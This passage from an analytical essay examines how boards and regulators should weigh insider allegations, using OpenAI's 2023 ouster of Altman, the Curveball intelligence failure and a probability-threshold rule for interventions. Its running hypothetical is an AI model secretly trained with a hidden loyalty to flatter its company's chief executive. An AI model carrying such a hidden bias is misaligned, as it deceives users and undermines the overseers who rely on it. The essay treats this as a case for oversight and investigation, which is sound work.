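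Some of the memo rested on his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The larger problem was that directors could count the same evidence twice. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati had also taken her doubts to board members. A director who heard from Murati and then read the memo might think two executives had independently reported the same episodes, when many of the details came from Murati both times.

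### What the directors had seen for themselves

The board publicly accused Altman of misleading it, and the directors were witnesses to what he had told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 he told them a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, or that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. He said he did not benefit from the fund.

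Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley said that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

These episodes are better evidence for the board's charge than most of the memo, because the directors knew first-hand what Altman had or hadn't told them. The GPT-4 approvals were also easy to check, assuming the committee kept a list of its decisions. An omission is harder to interpret, because a chief executive can leave out something he thinks is unimportant.

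### Did the lawyer say what Altman said he had?

One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a lawyer's opinion. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release, and was probably the same body as the committee shared with Microsoft. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), published in The Verge, reports her sworn account. Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need this board's review. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

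Murati's check was good because Altman had attributed the decision to people she could ask, and few other checks could change a director's estimate as much in one conversation. Suppose a director thinks it 60% likely that Altman misreported the legal advice. The director expects Kwon to contradict Altman 90% of the time if Altman misreported it, and 15% of the time if he did not, since Kwon might have forgotten what he said. A contradiction would raise the probability to 90%, and a confirmation would lower it to 15%.

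Sutskever never had that conversation. The screenshots in this section of the memo all came from Murati, and he accepted her account of how Kwon had reacted. He also admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review, though he had thought he knew at the time.

Even if Kwon contradicted Altman, that would not prove that Altman had lied. Kwon might have said something ambiguous, or another lawyer might have advised Altman. Murati herself called the difference "misalignment". A director could have asked Kwon for his exact words, the date and any written record, and then asked Altman whom he had spoken to.

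The allegation had grown by the time of the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a governance expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was giving an opinion on assumed facts. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony contradicts the claim that it had no review.

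News reports of the trial need similar care. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) took the safety-board exchange from The Verge, so it is not independent confirmation. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati as saying Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the same words to Musk, almost certainly by mistake.

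The director in the engineer's case could copy Murati's check. If the chief executive says the head of research approved the nine-day job as a routine experiment, she can ask the head of research before the two men can agree on an answer.

### Why the inquiry was small and fast

Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He was also afraid of a leak, so he sent it to the independent directors using a form of disappearing email.

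More interviews would have increased that risk. If six people each had a 10% chance of warning Altman, the chance that at least one would warn him would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. That is a good reason to be careful about the order and timing of interviews, but a weaker reason to hold none. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which suggests that precaution was not the only reason for the speed.

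Acting on unverified evidence hurt the directors when staff and investors demanded reasons. They had advisers, but apparently no findings from an outside law firm that they could cite. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati, who was by then interim chief executive.

Murati did not support the decision either. According to The Verge (2026), she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". But Khaleej Times reports that she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related" and that the removal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board had relied heavily on her evidence, and a director could have asked her beforehand what she thought the board should do.

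Without a public explanation, people could easily suspect the directors of other motives. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had discussed her removal from the board with Altman. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive, though he did not know which side had proposed the merger. None of this shows that Altman was honest with the board. But Toner was judging alleged deception that she had partly witnessed, and her own seat had been in question, so an outside investigator would have been particularly useful.

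### The WilmerHale review

An outside investigation began only after Altman had returned. The new board assigned it to two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who chose the law firm WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should leave would have meant reopening that settlement. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

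OpenAI says the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and company executives. The firm examined the management problems that staff had brought to the old board and others it found itself. The board announced the results on 8 March 2024, three months after hiring the firm (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

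According to OpenAI's summary, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns.

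The summary also says that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons. So WilmerHale accepted that they had lost trust in Altman, but the public doesn't know whether it thought they were right to. The summary does not mention Kwon or say whether Altman misreported the legal advice. The finding about product safety doesn't settle whether he did, because a director could consider GPT-4 Turbo safe and still object that Altman's account of its review was unreliable.

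OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) says WilmerHale submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI's account mentions only briefings to Taylor and Summers. Either way, outsiders have only the summary from OpenAI, WilmerHale's client. OpenAI could reasonably keep witnesses' names and legal advice private, but it could have published findings on each main allegation. It could also have let WilmerHale state whether the summary left out anything important, as METR and Redwood did for their report two years later.

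A comment on the forum post *An OA update* claims that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality and looked narrowly at the firing. The comment is unverified hearsay, and OpenAI describes a somewhat broader scope. If the claim about confidentiality is true, staff who criticised the newly reinstated chief executive would have known that he might learn what they had said.

### Was the board right to act?

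A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. Its oversight depends largely on what the chief executive tells it, and OpenAI's directors had several reasons to think Altman told them too little. Murati's later testimony supports their concern that he was sometimes deceptive, even though she opposed his dismissal.

Their fear of interference was also reasonable. The weekend after his dismissal, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told D'Angelo that one of the board's proposals would not work. Altman would probably have had at least as much influence if he had learned of the inquiry while still in charge. However, his quick return does not prove secrecy was necessary, because the staff might have been less hostile if the board had given them convincing reasons.

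The case for acting that week is weaker. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, and nothing in the public evidence suggests an emergency that would have made another week of checking dangerous. By Murati's account, the safety board had reviewed the model in question. The directors took an extreme first step before testing claims that a few conversations might have confirmed or refuted. Secrecy was a reason not to warn Altman early, but they could have secured the records and interviewed the witnesses, then heard his answers just before voting.

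They had several options short of dismissal:

- Hire a law firm that reported only to the independent directors, and have it copy the relevant messages and records before Altman knew of the inquiry.
- Compare the safety committee's list of approvals with the minutes of what Altman had told the board.
- Interview Kwon, Lightcap and the people the memo suggested, all on the same day, so that they had little time to compare accounts or warn Altman.
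- Ask Altman specific questions, such as which lawyer had said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, and when.
- Order the safety board to report its decisions directly to the directors.
- Give Altman a formal warning that set out what he had to tell the board in future.
- Put him on paid leave and announce a date by which the law firm would report.

Putting Altman on paid leave might have provoked the same revolt, but the directors could have told staff and investors that an outside firm was investigating and when it would finish. Getting reports directly from the safety board would have helped the directors whether or not Altman had lied, because they would no longer have relied on him to learn which models had passed review.

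## Curveball: a false insider account that helped start a war

The United States justified its invasion of Iraq in March 2003 partly with an Iraqi engineer's lies. He had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks. American investigators later searched Iraq and found no such factories. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, examined how this had happened and published its *Case Study* on Iraq in 2005.

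### Why analysts believed him

The engineer, whom the National Security Archive (2007) names as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. US officials called him Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He later said that he had led a team that fitted out trucks to brew biological agents, and had helped assemble one in July 1997 at Djerf al-Naddaf, a group of warehouses near Baghdad.

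German intelligence questioned Curveball until September 2001 and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out 95 reports based on them. In the 1990s, US agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they stated with "high confidence" in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had them, largely because of Curveball's account.

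Curveball gave dimensions and temperatures for the equipment, named more than a dozen colleagues and helped the Germans build a scale model of the site. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* highlights a remark in the commission's report that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. The CIA counted this result in his favour, but it showed only that Iraq could have built such a factory.

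Part of his work history was also real. He had been a trainee at an engineering centre in Baghdad, though he told the Germans he was a project manager. US intelligence confirmed that some buildings were where he said they were. At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an officer from the branch that handles spies objected that this, in the commission's words, "merely established" that he had been to the location, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

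Curveball's story fitted what analysts already suspected. Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme and admitted it only in 1995. UN inspectors had wondered since 1992 whether it used mobile factories, and in 1994 they stopped some ice-cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. Curveball said the truck programme began in 1995, just as Iraq was disclosing its fixed factories. But anyone who followed the news could have built a story around the same events. According to the Los Angeles Times, the CIA's chief analyst on the case said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the officer replied that Curveball had got them there too.

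Even the gaps in Curveball's account made him seem more credible. A German analyst told the newspaper that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed to know more. If analysts treat both detail and missing detail as signs of honesty, the amount of detail can't help them judge whether a source is honest.

### Who was supposed to check?

The DIA's human intelligence branch told the commission that it was only a "conduit" for Curveball's reports and that judging them was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether the reports were consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had seen what he described. The National Intelligence Estimate then called him "credible", which apparently meant that his claims were technically plausible, but most readers would have thought that someone had vetted him.

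The Germans would not let American officials question Curveball, saying he disliked Americans and spoke no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had survived an accident with biological agents. The Los Angeles Times says this was a doctor whom the Germans introduced as one of their own. The medical tests were inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. His English should have made the CIA doubt the Germans' reasons for keeping him away. The CIA did not get to question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

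The lack of contact also made it hard to know what he had claimed. The Germans interviewed him in a mixture of languages and wrote summaries in German, which the DIA translated into English. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that the source had been present when the factories were running and when the accident killed 12 technicians. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that he had never claimed to have seen production and had only heard rumours of the accident. They had an interest in blaming the Americans, and the commission says he did claim to have been there. An interview with him might have settled this before the speech, but the Germans were still refusing to allow one.

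### Four sources or one?

Powell (2003) told the council that Curveball's account "has been corroborated by other sources" and described three of them. The commission found serious problems with all three.

| How Powell described the source | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| A chemical engineer and eyewitness (Curveball) | He gave about 100 reports, which the CIA withdrew in 2004 |
| A civil engineer | He gave one report in 2001 and contradicted it in October 2003 |
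| A source "in a position to know" | He gave one report, but the CIA discovered that he was not its direct source |
| A major who had defected | He gave one report, and the DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |

The major had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, a group of exiles opposed to Saddam Hussein. The DIA sent out its warning about him but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to connect the two from memory. By July 2002 they were using the report again. The October estimate cited a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted the major as an unnamed defector, which made a discredited source look like independent reporting. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's speech but did not realise that one of its claims came from the major.

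Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that Iraq has mobile factories, and considers each man's account four times as likely if the factories exist as if they do not. The odds formula gives very different results depending on which accounts she counts:

| Accounts counted | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the factories exist |
|---|---|---|
| All four, as independent | 4⁴ = 256 | 98% |
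| All except the major's | 4³ = 64 | 94% |
| Only Curveball's | 4 | 50% |
| None | 1 | 20% |

Acting on the DIA's warning would have lowered the probability by only four points, because three apparently independent accounts are still strong evidence. The analyst also needed to ask how the other two men knew what they reported. Nobody could have foreseen that the civil engineer would change his story after the invasion, but each man had supplied just one report. If she had judged each report 1.5 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, she would have reached a probability of 69%, which would justify an urgent search but hardly "high confidence".

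Intelligence services also reassured one another. German officials say their American colleagues told them many times that there were "three or four sources". A German supervisor who watched Powell's speech assumed that the Americans must also have extensive evidence from satellites and special forces. A CIA memo supporting Curveball said that several allied services had judged his reporting reliable, but they had all assessed the same man's reports, so their agreement was not corroboration.

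After the invasion, American troops found two trailers of equipment. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some parts resembled those on the trucks he had described. The CIA then presented the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### Doubts that did not reach Powell

Several people had warned the CIA. In April 2002 another foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's, wrote that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn, a CIA division chief had lunch with a German intelligence representative. According to the division chief, the German called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and said his service would deny this if asked.

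The division chief passed this on, but he thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had plenty of other evidence. The analysts knew how much depended on Curveball, but they trusted him. At the meeting in December, an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, heard both sides and accepted the chief analyst's view because he regarded her as the expert on the case. His written summary played down the objections.

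In late January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany reported that the Germans had not been able to verify Curveball's information. The division chief says he then warned McLaughlin in person, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says he mentioned problems with the reporting to the CIA's director, George Tenet, the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin and Tenet deny this. McLaughlin wrote that he would "never have permitted" Powell to use the material if he had known. Two colleagues remember the division chief telling them about the conversation with McLaughlin, one of them shortly afterwards. Their accounts make it less likely that he invented the conversation later, but neither colleague heard it.

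The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, though perhaps not the full case against Curveball. It found no evidence that anyone at the CIA had told Powell about these doubts. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Curveball said that trucks could drive in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001, but CIA analysts set it aside or suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They had some basis for this, because information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken part of the wall and rebuilt it.

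UN inspectors checked Curveball's account within days of Powell's speech, on 8 February according to the Los Angeles Times and 9 February according to the commission. The doors were locked, so one inspector crawled in through a metal flap and climbed over a pile of corn. He took samples from the floor and walls and found no trace of biological agents. The building had no garage doors where Curveball had described them, and the wall was solid, permanent and six feet high.

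Biological inspectors returned to the site later that month, when IAEA (2003) described it as belonging to a state seed company. According to the text reproduced by Al-Bab, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

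American officials already had a way to explain failed searches. In a September 2001 memo, the CIA had written that the inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" indicated that the factories were "well hidden". Powell had told the council how hard it would be to find 18 trucks among the thousands on Iraq's roads. That is a fair reason not to read too much into an empty warehouse, since a truck can leave before inspectors arrive. But UNMOVIC (2003), the UN inspection body, reported that it had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about any of them in advance.

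The wall was much stronger evidence than the missing trucks because it contradicted a specific claim Curveball had made. If such a wall is 5% likely when his description is accurate and 50% likely when it is not, the odds that he is right should fall to a tenth of what they were. The images showed the wall in May 1997, two months before he claimed to have assembled a truck there. Since he did not know about it, he was probably not at the site when he said he was.

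CIA analysts who had defended Curveball disproved his story in Iraq. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began, and travel records showed that he was abroad during the supposed accident. When the CIA interviewed him in 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA thinks he lied to get asylum, and the Germans say he largely stopped cooperating once he had it.

### Did he cause the war?

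Curveball probably did not cause the war by himself. Shortly before Powell's speech, a CIA supervisor wrote to the doctor who had met Curveball that "this war is going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said. The supervisor later told Senate investigators that this was only his opinion. Powell also accused Iraq of having chemical weapons and seeking nuclear ones, based on other evidence that also turned out to be wrong.

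But those accusations were partly connected. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) said much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones. Without Curveball, the case for war would have been weaker on both biological and chemical weapons.

The commission did not claim that Curveball had caused the war, and its mandate did not allow it to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. It blamed poor checking and an assumption about Iraq that analysts had gradually come to hold so firmly that they gave contrary evidence little weight. It found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' conclusions. This finding relies heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and people can feel pressure to reach a conclusion even when nobody tells them to. An Energy Department analyst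 denied any pressure over Iraq's nuclear programme, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding it.

The war killed well over 100,000 people. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived if Curveball had told the truth, but if his lie made the war just one percentage point more likely, it still caused more than 1,000 deaths in expectation.

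A former CIA official told the Los Angeles Times that Iraqi officials searched the country for the trailers in a panic after Powell's speech, afraid that the story was true. They could not produce factories that did not exist, and many people took this as further proof of deceit.

### How this could happen at an AI company

An engineer at an AI company could describe in convincing detail how someone planted a secret loyalty in a model. Outside researchers could train a small model the way she described and find that the method worked. Like the contractors who copied Curveball's design, they would have shown that the method was possible but not that the company had used it.

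The director might also hear the story through a lawyer or campaign group that refuses to identify the engineer. Fear of retaliation is a good reason to withhold the name, but the director should find out whether the intermediary has checked any of the story or only passed it on. The director could send written questions, or ask for someone both sides trust to interview the engineer alone and compare her story with her employment records. A CIA officer told SpyTalk, a publication about intelligence, that Curveball's employment records had exposed his story within two days of the team's arrival in Baghdad. Such records were out of reach before the war, but a company's board can usually get its own staff records in an afternoon.

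A deadline makes these checks easier to skip. Powell's staff spent several days removing doubtful claims from his speech, but they were asking the CIA whether it stood by its reports, and it did. A board that has to vote on a model's release the next morning should ask what evidence would remain if the main source were lying. McLaughlin's aide told the commission that without Curveball there was one other human source, "but not much more".

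## How much evidence justifies which intervention

How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends on what she plans to do, and in particular on how much harm that action would cause if the allegation were false. Curveball's account was a good enough reason to send inspectors to a warehouse, but not to invade Iraq.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the allegation is true. Let B be the net benefit of intervening if it is true, and C the net harm of intervening if it is false. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, so intervening makes sense when:

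p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C. Dividing by B + C then gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If the benefit of acting on a true allegation (B) equals the harm of acting on a false one (C), the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if C is a ninth of B and rises to 90% if C is nine times B. Reversible steps usually need less evidence because being able to undo a mistake limits C. For example, a company can delete copies of logs it turns out not to need, but it can't easily win back staff who left when the board dismissed their chief executive.

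The decision-maker should measure B and C against what would otherwise happen. The alternative to pausing a model today is often pausing it next week with better evidence, in which case B is only the harm the model would do in that week.

Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, used the same inequality for preliminary injunctions, court orders that restrain someone until a trial settles the dispute. His version counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that damages paid later would not make good. In that case, a distributor of surgical staplers had posted a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could recover losses if the injunction proved wrong. A government that paused a company's model by mistake could similarly compensate the company. But it would be unwise to demand a bond from the engineer, who could not afford one.

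Posner said the formula was not a new legal standard, and conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on its factors. Other judges disliked it anyway. Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called it "intellectually diverting" and preferred the traditional standards. Still, two directors can use even rough numbers to see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much harm a mistake would do.

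### Five interventions and their assumed costs

Suppose a regulator believes that 2% of allegations like the engineer's are true, or odds of 1 to 49. If she then obtains a record with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent item of equal strength would raise the probability to about 67%, and a third to about 95%.

The table gives thresholds for five actions she or the board might take. The costs are invented, in millions of dollars, for a mid-sized company.

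| Intervention | Harm if false (C) | Benefit if true (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to preserve records | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| Demand for documents | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| On-site inspection | 3 | 25 | 11% |
| Two-week pause in using the model | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Removal of management | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Preserving records takes storage and a few days of staff time. A demand for documents adds lawyers' fees, and an inspection also disrupts work and may leak secrets. A pause costs two weeks of sales. Removing management could drive away staff. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 after the board fired the CEO.

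On these figures, the regulator's 2% starting estimate justifies only a preservation order, although US agencies can lawfully demand documents on mere suspicion. The first item of evidence justifies demanding documents and inspecting the site, and the second justifies the pause, but even 67% does not justify removing anyone.

The probability also has to be for the claim that the intervention depends on. The director's first estimates implied a 43% chance that someone had secretly run the training to favour the chief executive, but only a 26% chance that this had happened on his orders. Those estimates barely justified pausing the model and did not justify dismissing him.

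The threshold for a pause depends heavily on what the model is doing. If it merely flatters its owner, two more weeks might do $10 million of harm, and the threshold would be 80%. If it is helping someone make a biological weapon, the harm might be $10 billion and the threshold would be about 0.4%. An accuser who wants a quick pause therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the regulator needs evidence of how much harm is likely as well as evidence that the misuse happened.

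### The intelligence inspectors' 14 days

Existing laws set the required level of evidence in words instead of percentages. Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives an inspector general 14 days to decide whether an intelligence employee's complaint about an "urgent concern" appears credible. Since a December 2024 amendment, the 14 days start when the employee confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress, rather than when she files the complaint. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward to Congress what the inspector general sends.

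The law doesn't define "appears credible". A bar well below 50% would make sense, because the immediate result is only that members of Congress read the complaint. Employees of contractors can also use this route, so the engineer might qualify if her company worked for an intelligence agency and the alleged misuse concerned that work.

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, shows how little the deadlines can achieve. An intelligence employee filed it on 21 May 2025, alleging that someone had restricted a secret report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the acting inspector general concluded by 9 June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. Her office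 closed the matter that month without further investigation, and congressional leaders received the complaint only in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress*.

An allegation that an inspector can't assess may still be true. Under the decision rule, that uncertainty would usually be a reason to preserve the records and keep investigating, since both impose little burden.

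The complainant could still go to Congress directly, but only after Gabbard's office provided instructions for sending the material securely. CBS News attributes the delay to disputes over classification, a government shutdown and turnover among her staff. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Even if nobody meant to stall, the inspector's 14-day deadline was of little use because a later step depended on the accused person's office and had no effective deadline.

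### Searches and injunctions

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause, the standard for a US search warrant, as a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. The police had received an anonymous letter saying that a couple dealt drugs and predicting how they would travel to Florida and back. Officers confirmed much of the predicted journey, and the Court held that this was enough for a warrant even though the letter was wrong about one part.

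The Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, but has said that police need not show they are more likely right than wrong. A judge might well refuse a warrant at 17%, even though an inspection would be justified at that probability under the invented costs. A police search can be more intrusive than an inspection limited to job logs, so a higher threshold is reasonable. The engineer's allegation would also have to describe a crime, and secretly training a model to praise someone may not be one.

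A court order to pause the model would probably need stronger evidence. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, set out four things that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show:

- They are likely to win the case.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours them.
- The order is in the public interest.

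Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, to protect whales and other marine mammals. A lower court had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which Chief Justice Roberts called too lenient. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, mainly because it thought realistic training mattered more than the possible harm to the animals.

This test can conflict with the decision rule. The rule allows a pause at 17% if the stakes are high enough, but a claimant with a 17% chance of winning is not "likely" to win. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent came closer to the rule by favouring a sliding scale, on which a very strong case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. The majority's approach protects defendants from accusers who exaggerate the danger, but it could prevent a court from acting on a small chance of catastrophe.

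Roberts also faulted the lower courts for giving too little weight to senior officers' predictions about how the limits would affect training. An AI company with military customers could make a similar argument against a pause, as the Justice Department did for xAI's turbines.

### Inspections that go ahead unless someone stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the lowest threshold for an inspection. Under Article IX, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

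The accuser has to explain its concern, but nobody has to find the accusation probable. A low threshold is easier to defend here because the treaty limits C. Inspectors must be no more intrusive than the job requires, and the accused state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

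Yet no state appears to have ever used this power, perhaps because openly accusing another government can cause diplomatic harm even when an inspection does not. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. The paper questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have resolved the doubt about that site without risking irreversible damage to the wrong building.

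An AI regulator could use the treaty's procedure to inspect data centres. A panel independent of the company and its rivals would have 12 hours to block an inspection. Inspectors would start with job logs and examine the model's weights only if they found a reason to in the logs.

### Four ways an allegation can be false

The engineer may be honestly mistaken, since the unlabelled job she saw and the praise for the chief executive she later noticed from the model may be unrelated. The law should protect her even if she is wrong. The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* protects intelligence employees from reprisals unless they knew that their complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true.

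The insider may have a grievance. If the company refused to promote her in May and she made the allegation in June, she had a motive to invent it. If she made it in April, the refusal may have been retaliation. Her motive affects how far the director should rely on her word, but not how far to rely on a usage record that comes straight from the hosting firm.

A rival company or a foreign state could deceive the director by sending the engineer a doctored file, which she would pass on in good faith. Interviewing her to judge her honesty would not expose this, so the investigator should trace how each file reached her. An allegation that surfaces just before a share sale or a major release deserves extra checks, though an honest employee may also speak up then because time is running out.

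A deliberate deception can include forged records, and the possibility of forgery can account for most of the doubt about a document even when forgery is unlikely. Suppose the engineer produces an email in which the chief executive orders the biased training. The director thinks such an email would turn up 70% of the time if the allegation is true. If it is false, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody is forging anything, in which case such an email would turn up only 1% of the time. She puts the remaining 10% on deliberate deception, in which case a forged email would turn up 60% of the time. The probability of seeing the email if the allegation is false is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. If she finds the same email on a server that no forger could have reached, the 0.1 × 0.6 term drops out and the ratio rises to about 78.

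The threshold can also affect how many false allegations a regulator receives. Suppose it receives 100 allegations a year, of which two are true. Rivals learn that one plausible document will trigger an inspection, and they submit another 100 allegations, all false. The starting probability that an allegation is true falls from 2% to 1%, and a document with a likelihood ratio of 10 now raises it to only 9%, below the 11% needed for an inspection. So the regulator should give less weight to the kind of document that people have learned to fake.

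### What a false allegation can damage

An order to pause all training could stop the company from repairing a dangerous flaw, for example by blocking an update that prevents the model from helping hackers. The order should therefore name the model and the suspected use, and let an outside engineer approve urgent repairs.

Inspections can leak secrets, because every person with a copy of the weights or code is another target for thieves. A rival might make an allegation in the hope of learning secrets from the inspection.

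Drastic action on early evidence can also discredit an honest source. If officials raid the wrong office and find nothing, the company will call the engineer a liar and her colleagues may decide to keep quiet. This can happen even if her allegation is true, so the regulator should subtract the risk of a failed search from B as well as counting it in C.

The worst danger may be that a government uses an allegation of hidden bias to force out managers it dislikes, or to demand that a model give answers it prefers. The engineer's allegation would be particularly easy to exploit, since an official could present his own political preferences as a correction to the chief executive's. Officials who investigate the company should have no say in choosing its next managers, and a court should be able to strike down any order that goes beyond the allegation.

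### The case against waiting for proof

Waiting for proof favours a wrongdoer who can delete the evidence. If a guilty executive has a 5% chance each day of erasing the key files, the files have a 51% chance of being gone after 14 days and a 79% chance after 30. Some harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, also happens too fast for a careful inquiry.

This is a good argument for acting early, but mainly in ways that are easy to reverse. A preservation order deals with the first problem at a threshold of about 1%. Under a similar US law, a government agency can require communications and cloud providers to keep existing records for 90 days without a judge's approval, and can renew the request once for another 90 days. In the engineer's case, the order should go to the hosting firm before it goes to the company, so that nobody at the company can erase the only copy after learning of the investigation.

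Preserving records does not stop fast harm, which may require a pause before anyone has heard the company's side. Federal courts limit how long such emergency orders can last. A temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days. A judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees.

Shortening a pause doesn't always lower its threshold. If the harm from the misuse and the losses from the pause both build up steadily, halving the pause halves both B and C, so the threshold stays the same. A short pause needs less evidence when most of its benefit comes early. Suppose a three-day pause costs $5 million, because few customers leave that quickly, and brings a benefit of $30 million, because investigators can copy the model before anyone alters it. The threshold is then 14%, so the regulator could order this pause after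 the first item of evidence.

The pause should end automatically when its time runs out, unless the investigators persuade a judge to renew it. The preserved records should stay protected until the inquiry finishes. A complaint waiting for approval from the accused should go to the next reader automatically, which would have prevented much of the delay in the Gabbard case.

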